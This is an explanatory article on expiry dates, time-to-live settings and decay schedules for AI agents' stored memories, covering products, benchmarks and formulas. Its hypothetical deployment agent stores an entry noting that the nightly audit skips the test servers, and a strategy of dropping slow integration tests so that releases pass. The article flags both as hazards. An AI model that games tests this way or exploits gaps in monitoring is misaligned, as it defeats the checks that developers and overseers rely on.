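# Expiry dates and decay schedules for the stored memories of AI agents

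## What AI agents store, and the ways an entry can be forgotten

An expiry date is a rule that removes a saved note from use after a fixed period. A decay schedule is a formula that makes the note count for less as time passes. Developers apply both to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that can run commands, edit files and call other software, sometimes working on one job for weeks. The model does not learn from this work, because its weights, the billions of numbers set in training, do not change. Each working session also starts with an empty prompt, so anything the agent needs from an earlier session must be stored as text outside the model.

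An agent's memory store is a database or a set of files from which software puts saved text back into the prompt, and each saved item is called an entry. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for agents that run on the company's own servers, lists user preferences, project conventions and prior mistakes as typical contents. One such store holds at most 2,000 entries of up to 100 kB each, so it can contain far more text than anyone will read by hand.

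### How an entry reaches the prompt

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a memory system into formation, evolution and retrieval. In formation, the system selects text worth saving from what a task produced, such as tool output, plans and error messages. In evolution, it fits the new text into the store by merging duplicates, settling contradictions and discarding what seems useless. In retrieval, it turns the current situation into a search query and returns the matching entries. The survey's formula for the agent's next action is a = π(o, m, Q), where o is what the agent observes now, m is the retrieved text and Q is the task. Stored entries affect an action only through m, so an entry that no search returns has no effect on what the agent does unless another entry contains the same content.

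In a worked example in Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation, a user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, for help with a customer's support ticket. Claude first requests a listing of its memory directory, and the developer's application returns two file names, one for service guidelines and one for refund policies. Claude then requests the guidelines, reads them and drafts a reply. Claude only requests memory operations, and the application carries them out on storage that the developer controls, so the developer can enforce a retention rule there whatever the model does. The tool also adds an instruction to the prompt telling the agent to assume that its context may vanish at any moment and to record its progress, so agents that follow it write a lot to memory.

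### Five entries from one agent

Imagine an agent that releases new versions of an online shop's software. It started on 2 March. By 1 April its memory store includes these entries:

| Kind | Text of the entry | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Environment fact | The staging database runs on server db-2. Source: deploy/staging.yaml, line 14. | 2 March |
| Grant with a later prohibition | Dana, the release manager, allows restarts of the payment service without asking. Added later: Dana forbids restarts during quarter-end billing, the last two days of each quarter. | 3 March, extended 17 March |
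| Record of its own action | Rolled back release 4.2 on the test servers. The nightly audit covers only the production servers. | 11 March |
| Strategy | If the integration tests time out, rerun them without the slow ones. The release then goes through. | 13 March |
| Lesson | If a release changes the database structure, run the migration before starting the new code. Release 4.3 did it the other way round and took the checkout down. | 24 March |

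The first entry names its source, as entries in real products also do. GitHub (2026), an engineering post on the memory of the company's Copilot coding agents, shows a sample entry with a subject, a fact, citations and a reason. The fact is that a version number must match in three places, and the citations give the file and line of each, so an agent can check the fact in a few read operations.

The second entry mixes a grant, which is a permission somebody gave, with a prohibition, but enforces neither. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that the model treats memory as context and that anyone who needs to block an action for certain should use a hook, a piece of code that runs before the action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 435 works, would require more than a sentence of text for such a record. Its model of a stored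 item has eight fields, including who authorised it, where it applies, where it came from and whether anyone may revise it. The survey finds that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

The third entry is self-knowledge, meaning an entry about the agent's own past actions, abilities, limits or circumstances. Its first sentence is an ordinary log line, but its second records where nobody is monitoring. The fourth entry saves time but also describes how to get around a safety check. The fifth is the kind of hard-won lesson that people give agents a memory to keep.

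### Why remove anything

Storage is cheap, so forgetting needs a justification other than saving space. The oldest is clutter. Hu and colleagues list noise, slower retrieval and interference from outdated knowledge among the problems of a store that only grows.

Stale entries, which were true when the agent wrote them but no longer are, do more harm. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents navigating maps with lethal squares, using remembered layouts that had since changed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, agents that trusted the stale memory succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%, while agents with no memory succeeded in 28.8% and died in 28.0%. The penalty varied across the four models tested, but for all of them, checking each entry before relying on it was safer than trusting it unchecked.

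Privacy is the third reason. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, describes an everyday case in which a customer has used the European right to erasure, but their record still appears among a recommender's candidates. The search worked correctly, but the record should not have been kept. The last reason is specific to agents. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that an agent's record of its own actions helps people monitor it but also creates new dangers, which is a reason to limit entries like the one about the nightly audit.

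### Ranking lower, marking invalid, deleting

The mildest way to forget an entry is to keep it in storage but rank it lower in search results. Mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, offers this as an option that is off by default. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay* documentation, the search multiplies each entry's relevance score by a factor between 0.3 and 1.5, depending on when and how often earlier searches returned it. An entry with a relevance score of 0.9 that has been idle for a year drops to 0.27, below a just-used entry whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.30. The old entry's text is unchanged, and turning the option off immediately restores the earlier order.

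Ranking a memory lower helps reduce clutter but does little for privacy, since, as Ding and colleagues point out, the right query can still retrieve it. Users who ask an agent to forget something may not realise that it has only been ranked lower. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asking the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud registers a downvote. Deleting the memory permanently takes a separate step in the user's or repository's GitHub settings.

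Marking an entry invalid keeps its text in the store with a note that it no longer holds. Zep, which stores an agent's memory as a graph of dated facts, gives each fact four timestamps. According to Zep's *Facts* page, two record when the fact started and stopped being true in the world, and the other two record when Zep created it and when Zep marked it as invalidated. The prompt includes the fact with its date range. If the operators move the staging database on 20 March, the old address gets that end date and a new entry records the new address. An engineer investigating a failed release from 15 March can still see which server the agent was using. Zep infers the start and end dates from the text it receives, and it warns developers that these dates do not establish that the fact is true.

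An expiry date can put an entry in the same condition even when nothing in the world has changed. Under Mem0's *Memory Expiration* rules, ordinary searches skip an entry once its date passes. A program can still fetch it by ID, and clearing the date makes it searchable again. Mem0 treats an entry with a malformed date as unexpired, so a typing error can keep it in search results. The agent therefore won't normally retrieve an invalid or expired entry, but anyone with access to the store can still read it.

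Deleting an entry can leave copies of its contents elsewhere in the system, and agents make many copies because the model writes new entries out of old ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had language models write the memory for ten long conversations that contained planted secrets, then deleted the source messages in the ordinary way. An attacker with every file and the current encryption keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets from the memory that the largest model had written. The copies were in summaries, extracted facts, search indexes, unused database pages and backups. *Forget the Lineage* also reports, from a reading of Mem0's code, that its delete operation writes the deleted entry's old text into a history table.

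One remedy encrypts each entry under a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the entry. Destroying one key then makes every entry derived from it unreadable, and in testing an attacker recovered nothing. The method also destroys entries that didn't need to be forgotten. When the model wrote its summaries from whole sessions, forgetting 1% of the conversation turns destroyed 73.0% of the derived entries, compared with 3.8% when it wrote from windows of four turns. Keeping the writing context small from the start therefore limits the loss in systems that expect deletion requests.

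*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested deletion requests on a range of memory systems, and in most of them nothing in the store changed. One simple retrieval system saved the request as a new entry. Deletion can also remove too much. Yang's test suite includes sentences that contain two facts, only one of which should be deleted, and systems that cannot edit part of an entry necessarily fail those cases. The deployment agent's second entry also combines two facts. If Dana withdraws the grant and the software deletes the entry, the billing prohibition is lost too.

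The terms "forgetting" and "deletion" are used loosely enough to mislead a buyer. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, uses "forgetting" only for reducing the exposure of text that remains stored. But its "deletion" category includes a system that keeps every old revision and just leaves deprecated ones out of normal searches. The useful question for a vendor is whether the text still exists and who can access it.

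### Creation, last use, last check

Any rule that depends on age needs a starting point for the count. The agent wrote the staging database entry on 2 March, last compared it with the configuration file on 9 March, and last read it on 30 March. Under a 28-day limit, the entry has expired by 1 April if the count starts when the agent wrote it, but not if it starts at the last comparison or the last read.

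If the 28-day limit runs from creation, the entry is 30 days old and expires. If it runs from last use, the entry is two days old and stays, and each further release restarts the 28 days. If it runs from the last check, the entry is 23 days old and has five days left.

Now suppose the operators moved staging to a new server, db-5, on 20 March and left db-2 running for another team. The agent gets no error from db-2, so it keeps using the wrong machine, and each use renews the entry under the last-use clock. The creation clock does remove the bad address, but only by luck, because it would have removed a correct one on the same day. The last-check clock has not detected the move either, but it does measure the right thing, the time since the address was last confirmed, and the move happened within that time.

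Products measure an entry's age from different events, and several combine events, so the same retention period can have different effects. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time. GitHub deletes Copilot's entries after 28 days without use, and that timer may restart when Copilot has both validated an entry and used it. OpenSearch, a search engine with a memory feature for agents, counts from the last update. It enforces the limit with a job that runs once a day by default, so searches still return an expired entry until the next run. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a research system, ranks entries by last use, or by time of entry if the agent has never recalled them.

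The term "use" also needs a careful definition. Mem0 records a touch for every entry that a search returns, whether or not the entry helped with the task.

### Forgetting by time, by frequency of use and by importance

Hu and colleagues group the published methods by the signal they use. Time-based forgetting depends only on when the agent made the entry. MemGPT, an early memory system, drops the oldest messages when the prompt overflows, while other systems gradually reduce each entry's weight, following psychologists' forgetting curves for human memory. Frequency-based forgetting depends on retrieval. Some systems discard the entries retrieved least often, and MemOS, a memory system modelled on an operating system, discards the least recently retrieved. Importance-driven forgetting combines age and use with a judgement about content. Early versions computed a composite score, while later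 ones use a language model to judge which entries matter and prune the rest.

Time-based methods forget entries according to when they were created, and frequency-based methods according to their record of use. No category in the classification is based on when an entry was last checked. The survey covers contradictions between old and new entries separately, under "updating", which begins when new information arrives. If an address becomes outdated and no new information arrives, as with db-2, the change triggers neither forgetting nor updating.

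According to the survey, rules that discard the least recently used entries can delete knowledge that an agent rarely needs but cannot do without, so many systems avoid outright deletion when storage cost is not a constraint. For example, the deployment agent's migration lesson matters only for releases that change the database structure, perhaps two a year. If the agent last read it on 24 March, a rule that deletes entries after 28 days without use will remove it on 21 April, and the next such release can take the checkout down again.

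## Setting a fixed lifetime

A fixed lifetime, usually called a time-to-live (TTL), is the easiest retention rule to state, but a setting such as "28 days" doesn't fully specify what the software does. Products differ in how they date each entry, compare that date with the current time when the agent searches, delete expired entries, and decide whether anything restarts the count.

### Stamping, filtering and sweeping

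When the agent saves an entry, the software can store an expiry date with it. An entry written on 2 March with a 28-day lifetime would be stamped 30 March. Alternatively, the software can store only the writing date and apply the current lifetime at each check. Both methods give the same result until the operator changes the lifetime. If the operator cuts it to 14 days on 10 March, the entry with a stored expiry date still lasts until 30 March, while the entry with only a writing date expires on 16 March. The writing date is worth storing in both cases, because the software needs it to enforce a maximum age, which is a limit counted from creation that no use or update can extend.

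DynamoDB, a general-purpose database from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses an expiry date stamped on each item, and a background process deletes items after that date. AWS warns in *Working with expired items and time to live (TTL)* that expired items keep appearing in reads until they are deleted, and that the customer keeps paying to store and read them. According to an AWS support article, the process runs only when the table has spare capacity, so a busy table may keep expired items for longer. Adding a condition to every read that returns only items with a future expiry date prevents the agent from seeing expired ones, though late deletion still affects cost and privacy.

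If only periodic sweeps enforce expiry, a memory can outlast its limit by as much as the interval between sweeps. An extra day makes little difference for a server address with a 28-day limit, but it can matter a great deal for an expired permission, since the agent may act on that permission during the extra day.

LangGraph, a framework for building agents made by the company LangChain, keeps long-lived entries in a component called the store. Entries do not expire unless the developer sets a lifetime, and LangChain's server then checks for expired entries every five minutes by default. When developers use the LangGraph library directly, it does not run these checks unless they set an interval. LangChain notes that developers using the PostgreSQL version of the store must also call a function that starts the checks. If they set a lifetime but forget that call, the store never removes expired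 entries.

The agent memory product from the database company SurrealDB expires facts without deleting them. Facts taken from conversation last seven days by default, according to SurrealDB's *Caching and invalidation*. An hourly sweep then writes the current time into the fact's "valid until" field. Ordinary reads no longer return the fact, but queries about the past still can.

That date is easy to misread. Suppose the deployment agent learned the staging database's address, db-2, in a chat on 2 March, and the address stayed correct until the 20th. The sweep would close the fact on 9 March, so an engineer who later queried the store for the address valid on 15 March would get no answer. The field records when the software stopped using the fact, but the engineer will take it for when the fact stopped being true. Zep avoids this by keeping separate timestamps for the two.

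### What restarts the clock

In LangGraph, reading an item restarts its timer by default, and so does a search that returns it, even if the agent doesn't use the result. A developer can switch this off for the whole store or for a single call, and then only a write restarts the timer. Switching it off is usually better for facts about the environment, because reading a stored address doesn't confirm that it's still correct.

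The same LangGraph configuration file also sets a lifetime for threads, the saved state of a conversation or job, but by default activity does not extend it. The clock starts when the lifetime is applied, and when it runs out, the server deletes the whole thread. With a 30-day setting, an agent could lose its saved state on day 30 in the middle of a job. The alternative setting, "keep_latest", deletes only older saved states and restarts the clock whenever a run finishes. Agents that work for weeks need that setting or no thread expiry.

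Google's Memory Bank lets developers set one lifetime for entries that a program uploads, another for entries that the service generates from conversations, and a third for existing entries that it updates. An update sets the expiry to the time of the update plus the third lifetime, so even a small edit renews the whole entry. When Dana's billing prohibition went into the deployment agent's second entry on 17 March, a rule like this would also have renewed the restart permission of 3 March, which nobody had reconfirmed.

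An update can also shorten an entry's life. If new entries last 30 days and updated ones last 10, an entry created on 1 March and edited on the 6th would expire on the 16th instead of the 31st. All these settings are optional, and a developer can choose either one default for everything or the separate periods. Google Cloud's *Class TtlConfig (1.151.0)* states that setting one clears the other, so adding a general default later silently discards the separate periods.

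OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention* page describes pinning, which exempts an entry from the retention rule without changing its age. Someone who unpins a year-old entry may therefore lose it the next time the rule runs.

### Entries older than the rule

Teams often add a retention rule after an agent has been running for months, when the store already holds thousands of entries. A new default lifetime in LangGraph applies only to items created after the developer deploys it. Existing items, which are the most likely to be stale, stay indefinitely, and LangChain advises deleting them by hand.

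OpenSearch does the opposite. Its retention feature is experimental and off by default, but once an operator enables it and sets a policy, the policy applies to everything already in the container. In OpenSearch's own example, setting a limit of 100 sessions on a container that holds 10,000 deletes the 9,900 least recently updated. Cluster-wide defaults also apply to containers that have no policy, so to exempt a container, the operator has to set its policy explicitly to null.

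An operator who switches on a rule in LangGraph should therefore plan a separate clean-up of existing entries. In OpenSearch, the operator should first list what the rule would delete and pin anything worth keeping. If the clean-up gives old entries a new expiry date, it's better to spread the dates over several weeks. Otherwise all the old entries are deleted on one day, and any mistake in the rule shows up only after it has affected all of them.

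OpenSearch can also limit a store by number of entries, so how long an entry lasts depends on how much the agent writes. With a limit of 2,000, an agent that writes 50 entries a day keeps each for about 40 days. If a noisy task makes it write 400 a day, entries last five days, and the store deletes older facts regardless of their content.

### Records that outlive their source

Many memory stores have two layers, a raw record of what happened and shorter entries that a language model wrote from it. A lifetime set on one layer need not affect the other. AgentCore Memory, AWS's hosted memory service for agents, keeps the raw layer as events, such as a user's message or an agent's reply. Events can have a lifetime of 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Memory* reference. In the background, the service extracts summaries, facts and preferences into long-term records and merges them with existing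 ones, according to AWS's *Memory types*.

Those records remain after their source event is deleted by hand, according to AWS's *Use short-term memory*. They also seem to survive the event's automatic expiry, since long-term records had no built-in lifetime until October 2026, when AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* announced one. Before then, a developer who set a 30-day limit on events and thought of it as the agent's retention period was probably keeping the extracted facts indefinitely. Since that release, the developer can limit both events and long-term records but has to configure each.

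Some records now have no source event. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026) describes an operation that sends content straight to extraction without storing it as an event. Only the record lifetime applies to these records.

If a source record expires before a memory drawn from it, nobody can check the memory against its source. Suppose the deployment agent's events expire after 30 days. On 12 April it loses the transcript of the session in which it skipped the slow integration tests, but it keeps the strategy it drew from that session. A reviewer who finds the strategy in May can't see which tests the agent skipped or whether they would have failed.

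Merging records can restart their lifetime. HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a repost of an article by Sah, Sehwag and Albanese of AWS, describes a nightly job from before the built-in lifetime existed. The job deletes records more than 90 days old, then has a model combine low-scoring records into one new record, which replaces the originals. The service sets the creation time, so the new record's age starts at zero. A fact merged on day 89 can last until day 179, or longer if it is merged again.

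The strict remedy is to give each derived entry the earliest expiry date among its sources. No derived entry can then outlive a source, but a merged entry of ten facts will be deleted within a day if one of its sources has a day left. The key-destruction method of Ameur and colleagues similarly destroyed entries nobody had asked to forget. The remedy works best when the software merges only entries with similar dates. It is often too strict for a general lesson drawn from many sessions, since the lesson was written so that the transcripts could be deleted.

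Another approach records which entries depend on which to handle changes to a source. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that looks for the stored records a new piece of evidence directly replaces, passes the change to everything that depends on them, and checks for stale premises before the agent answers. It keeps old records as history. The test cases are small, with one new item of evidence, six earlier memories and a chain of dependencies two links long, so they give little idea of how well the method would work with thousands of memories. SurrealDB does something similar for the chat answers it saves for reuse. It reuses an answer only if every fact the answer cited is still current, and by default only within an hour.

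Old versions of a memory are stored separately and have their own expiry period. Google's Memory Bank saves an unchangeable revision each time a memory is created or modified and keeps it for 365 days unless the developer sets another period, according to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*. A team that promises its users deletion after 30 days should set the expiry period for both memories and revisions.

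### Working out the number

A sensible lifetime depends on how fast the fact changes. Suppose that facts of a certain kind last L days on average, and that a change is equally likely on any day, however long it has been since the last one. Each day the fact then has a chance of about 1/L of changing. The chance that it survives t days is exp(−t/L), so the chance that an entry is stale at age t is

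P(stale) = 1 − exp(−t/L).

With L = 60, an entry has a 37% chance of being stale at 28 days, but most entries in the store are younger than that. For a lifetime of T days, the average chance over all ages from 0 to T is 1 − (L/T)(1 − exp(−T/L)), or about 20% for T = 28. So if the agent draws evenly on entries of all ages, roughly one in five of the facts it uses is wrong.

The formula also shows the risk of refresh on use. If frequent reading keeps an address in the store for 90 days, there is a 78% chance that it is stale.

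Whether 37% is too high depends on what a mistake costs. Let B be the gain from using the entry if it is right, and C the loss if it is wrong, both compared with not having the entry at all. Using it pays on average as long as (1 − P) × B is greater than P × C, which means as long as P is below B/(B + C). Putting the staleness formula into that condition gives the longest age at which the agent should still use an unchecked entry:

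t = L × ln(1 + B/C).

| Average life of the fact (L) | C = B | C = 9B | C = 99B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4.9 days | 18 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 60 days | 41.6 days | 6.3 days | 14 hours |
| 365 days | 253 days | 38 days | 3.7 days |

The staging address belongs in the middle column or to the right of it, because a correct address saves the agent a quick look at a configuration file, while a wrong one makes it test a release against another team's database. A user's preferred report format belongs on the left, since a wrong guess does about as much harm as a right one does good. The formula can also be used to find the ratio of harm to benefit that a given lifetime assumes. For facts that last 60 days, a 28-day lifetime makes sense only if a wrong entry does at most 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

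An operator can estimate L from the history of changes. If ten configuration values are followed for 24 days and four changes occur, the estimate is 240 days of observation divided by four, or 60 days. Four changes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for L runs from about 23 to 220 days, so the 6.3-day limit in the table could be anything from 2.5 to 23 days. A version-control log covering a year or two will usually give a much tighter estimate without any new monitoring.

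Averaging the lifetimes of different kinds of facts is also misleading. If half the facts in a store last ten days on average and half last 110, the overall average is 60 days. But after 28 days, 58% of entries are stale, rather than the 37% expected from a 60-day average, because nearly all the short-lived facts have changed by then.

### When changes don't come at random

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely on any day, which is not true of scheduled releases. If the staging configuration changes every 60 days on a published date, an entry written the day after a release is good for 59 days, and one written the day before is good for one day. The right expiry date is therefore the date of the next release, whenever the agent wrote the entry.

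If the agent doesn't know when changes are due, and its entries fall at random points in the cycle, the chance that an entry is stale rises linearly with its age, as t/60. It reaches 47% at 28 days, compared with 37% under random change. The limit for C = 9B falls only from 6.3 days to 6.0, but for C = B it falls from 41.6 days to 30. The exact pattern of change therefore matters much more for long lifetimes than for short ones.

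New facts often change sooner than old ones. Somebody may correct last week's setting tomorrow, while a setting that has stood for three years will probably still be there next month. In that case the relevant age is that of the fact, not the entry, so the agent should save the date of the last change with the value if its source has one. Changes also come in groups. A single migration can move twenty servers in an afternoon, so an agent that finds one wrong address has good reason to distrust the other nineteen, however recently it saved them.

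*STALE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents notice when a memory is no longer true, used a language model to estimate how long each new fact would remain relevant. The prompt divides facts into three groups. If the text gives a duration, such as six weeks, the model calculates the exact end date. For a temporary condition, such as an urgent deadline, it estimates the date using common sense. For a lasting change, such as a move to another city, it picks a date far in the future.

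A developer could run a similar prompt each time the agent saves an entry, but would have to change the wording. The benchmark uses its prompt to get the latest plausible date, which is useful for writing fair test questions but too late for an expiry date. An agent that acts on entries needs the date when the chance that an entry is stale reaches B/(B + C), which is usually much earlier.

### One lifetime for everything

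The main objection to a fixed lifetime is that age is a poor test of truth. The rule deletes old facts that are still true and keeps recent ones that are false. With L = 60 and a 28-day limit, 63% of entries are still true when they expire, while about 20% of those in the store are false. Changing the limit reduces one error only by increasing the other. With a 6.3-day limit, 5% of stored entries are false, but 90% of the entries it removes are still true.

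No lifetime of practical length can solve the problem of recent false entries. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested memory systems on facts that change, including configuration settings and software dependencies. Ordinary search returned the old and new values together without showing which was current. A fixed rule that removes the old value when a new one arrives cut errors from stale facts to about zero. Answers took about 2.1 seconds with this rule, compared with 16 to 24 seconds when a language model re-ranked or verified the results. When a replacement value arrives, removing the old one is clearly better than waiting for it to expire.

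Defenders of fixed lifetimes have two replies, the first being that one store can use several lifetimes. Sah, Sehwag and Albanese suggest 30 to 60 days for summaries of conversations, 6 to 12 months for facts and preferences, and perhaps no limit for procedures. They offer these as starting points, without experimental evidence. The numbers look reasonable for preferences, but a fact that lasts 60 days on average has a 95% chance of being stale after six months. Having no limit for procedures would be a bad idea without the validity checks they recommend as things change. One of the failures that prompted the HKU SPACE repost was an agent that kept giving deployment advice from a superseded runbook.

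SurrealDB's categories have a related weakness. Facts from conversation expire after seven days, while facts from documents and facts about a user's identity never expire by default. So the staging address would last a week if Dana mentioned it in chat and indefinitely if the agent read it in a document, although the server moves on the same day either way. Categories help when they are based on how fast facts change and how much harm a mistake would do, and an entry's source is only a rough substitute for either.

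The second reply is that a fixed lifetime works as a backstop behind better methods. Sah, Sehwag and Albanese concede that it does not depend on whether a memory is still useful, but defend it as a hard limit on how much accumulates. It also covers changes that replacement misses because they never reach the memory store, such as the staging database's move to db-5.

A fixed lifetime can be far longer when it only backs up other methods of catching changes. Suppose those methods catch nine changes in ten as they happen. Unnoticed changes then come once every 600 days instead of every 60, and the limit for C = 9B rises from 6.3 days to 63. The agent then has to discard far fewer true facts, provided that the nine-in-ten rate has been measured and that reading an entry can't restart its lifetime.

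## Setting a decay schedule

A fixed lifetime keeps an entry at full weight until it expires, while a decay schedule gradually lowers its retention score. Software can use that score to rank search results, to decide what to delete, or both. Several of the best-known decay formulas for agents are based on a curve that describes how people forget.

### The human forgetting curve

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus spent seven months testing his own memory and published the results in 1885. As Murre and Dros recount in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), he memorized rows of 13 nonsense syllables, then relearned them after 20 minutes to 31 days and recorded how much effort the earlier learning saved. If a row took 25 repetitions at first and 20 the next day, the saving was 20%. The savings fell steeply within hours and then levelled off. Murre and Dros repeated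 the experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours on it, and got similar results.

Work on agent memory often cites Ebbinghaus for an exponential curve, on which the score loses a fixed fraction of its value per unit of time. But Ebbinghaus fitted a power function to his data in 1880 and a logarithmic one in 1885. The 1991 article *On the Form of Forgetting* compared a power function with five alternatives, including the exponential, in two experiments on people and one on pigeons, and the power function fitted best each time. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024) describes an earlier review by Rubin and Wenzel that tried 105 functions on 210 data sets. The four best, which did not include the ordinary exponential, were a logarithm, a power function, and an exponential and a hyperbola, both in the square root of time.

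The choice of curve matters most for old entries. An exponential with a half-life of 7 days and the power-type curve 1/(1 + t/7), with t in days, both give 0.5 on day 7. On day 70 the exponential gives 0.001 and the power-type curve 0.09. If the software deletes everything that scores below 0.05, it removes an entry after 30 days with the exponential and after 133 with the power-type curve.

The share of stored facts that are still true can have a long tail like this too. Suppose each fact has a constant chance of changing each day, but the chance differs from fact to fact. The fast-changing facts go out of date first, so the old entries that are still true are mostly about slow-changing things, and the share of true entries falls more and more slowly. If the daily rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/7, the share still true after t days is 1/(1 + t/7). A team that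 can sort its entries by how fast the facts change is better off with a separate exponential curve for each kind, but otherwise it has a reason to prefer the long-tailed curve.

### Two systems from 2023

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a companion chatbot a memory that fades by the formula

R = exp(−t/S).

R is the retention score, t is the time since the chatbot last recalled the entry, and S is the entry's strength. S starts at 1. Each recall raises S by 1 and resets t to zero, so the entry fades more slowly after each recall. The formula doesn't specify the unit of t or when to delete an entry. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026), which uses the rule in a talking toy for children, counts t in days and deletes an entry when R falls below a set minimum.

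With a minimum of 0.05, an entry lasts about 3 × S days after its last recall. An entry with no recalls lasts about 3 days, and one with S = 5 lasts about 15. Ten recalls in one afternoon count as much as ten spread over two months, although people remember better when they space out their repetitions.

The rule works badly for knowledge that is rarely needed. Suppose the deployment agent needs its migration lesson every 180 days. The lesson would need a strength of about 60 to survive the gap, but it can't build up 60 recalls if the agent needs it only twice a year. The shortcut of skipping the slow tests might come up at every release, and each recall would make it last longer, whether or not it is a good idea.

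Zhong and colleagues call the model "exploratory and highly simplified". They added forgetting to make a companion seem more natural, rather than to keep a software agent accurate. Their main test used 194 questions and ten days of simulated conversation, which is too short to show much about forgetting over months. Gupta and Hsu report that their tests didn't simulate the passage of time, so the forgetting rule had no effect on their scores.

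*Generative Agents* (2023), which simulated characters in a game world, uses decay only to rank memories. Each memory's rank depends on a weighted sum of its scores for recency, importance and relevance to the situation. The recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the character last retrieved the memory, so its half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.995, or about 138 game hours (5.8 game days).

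The effect of copying the 0.995 also depends on the next step, in which the system rescales each score so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 before adding the scores together. If the character retrieved every memory within the last 12 hours, the least recent one has a recency of 0.94 before this step and 0 after it. In a store that also has memories untouched for two months, the same memory keeps nearly all of its 0.94. How strongly age counts therefore depends as much on the other memories in the store as on the 5.8-day half-life.

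### FadeMem's two layers

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, built a more elaborate system with a long-term and a short-term layer. An entry's score after t days is

v(t) = v(0) × exp(−λ × t^β).

The exponent β is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. The decay rate λ is 0.1 × exp(−μ × I), where I is the entry's importance and μ sets how much importance slows the decay. Importance combines relevance to the agent's recent work, frequency of use and recency. An entry moves into the long-term layer when its importance reaches 0.7 and leaves when it drops below 0.3. The gap between these thresholds stops entries from switching back and forth between layers.

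The half-life is (ln 2/λ)^(1/β). At zero importance λ is 0.1, which gives 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term one. The two layers differ much more after 30 days, when an entry that started at 1 has a score of exp(−0.1 × 30^0.8), or 0.22, in the long-term layer and exp(−0.1 × 30^1.2), or 0.003, in the short-term one.

Those half-lives are reference values, because an entry of zero importance would not stay in the long-term layer. The paper gives no value for μ. If μ were 1, a long-term entry with an importance of 0.7 would have a half-life of 27 days.

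A change of layer can also cut a score abruptly. Under a literal reading of the formula with μ = 1, an entry that drops to the short-term layer on day 30 with an importance just under 0.3 goes from 0.32 to 0.01 at once. This could happen to the migration lesson. In a month without database changes, the lesson is unrelated to the agent's recent work, so its importance falls. If that moves it to the short-term layer, a deletion threshold of 0.05 would remove it.

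Reading an entry raises its score, but by less if the agent has read it often in the past few days, so ten recalls in one afternoon don't raise it too much. When a new entry arrives, a language model compares it with similar ones. If two contradict each other, the system weakens the older one, and the further apart their dates are, the more the older one's score drops. This handles quick corrections poorly. If Dana gives the agent the wrong server name and corrects it ten minutes later, the gap is almost zero and both names keep nearly their full scores. The previous section's replacement rule doesn't have this weakness.

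The last component is fusion, FadeMem's form of consolidation. A language model merges similar entries from the same period into one, unless a check finds that the merged text has lost information. The merged entry starts with at least the highest score among its sources, and the system divides its decay rate by 1 + ln n, where n is the number of sources. Merging five entries lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.038 and lengthens the half-life of a long-term entry with zero importance from 11 days to 37. A mistake in a merged entry can therefore last more than three times as long as one in an ordinary entry.

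Wei and colleagues tested FadeMem on LTI-Bench, their own synthetic benchmark, which simulates 30 days of conversation between a user and an agent. It contains 10,780 sequences of exchanges and includes deliberate contradictions. After 30 days, FadeMem retained 82.1% of the critical facts, meaning the user's preferences and constraints, using 55.0% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using 100%. FadeMem retained 71.0% of less important context and Mem0 69.1%. Mem0 lost over a fifth of the critical facts without saving any space, so the losses probably include facts that a system failed to extract or find.

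The gain in facts is modest, and the large gain is in storage, which is cheap. The evidence that fading produced either is weak. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, FadeMem scored 29.43 on questions that require combining several facts, against 28.37 for Mem0. The score is an F1, which measures how well the answer's words match the reference answer. Removing parts of FadeMem lowered it as follows:

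| Version of FadeMem | F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 29.43 |
| Without conflict resolution | 22.88 |
| Without the two layers | 19.45 |
| Without fusion | 13.63 |

Fusion mattered most. The paper reports no results without decay, so decay's own contribution is unknown. The version without fusion still used decay and did less than half as well as Mem0. The two systems are quite different, but the comparison gives no sign that decay helps much by itself.

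### What the shape parameter does

FadeMem's formula is a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last before they fail. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, write it as

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ),

where t is the time since the last successful retrieval. The scale η is the time at which the score reaches 0.37, whatever the shape. The shape κ sets how the loss is spread over time. The table compares three shapes with the power-type curve, all with a half-life of 7 days.

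| Curve | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 70 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, κ = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Weibull, κ = 1 (exponential) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| Weibull, κ = 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1/(1 + t/7) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

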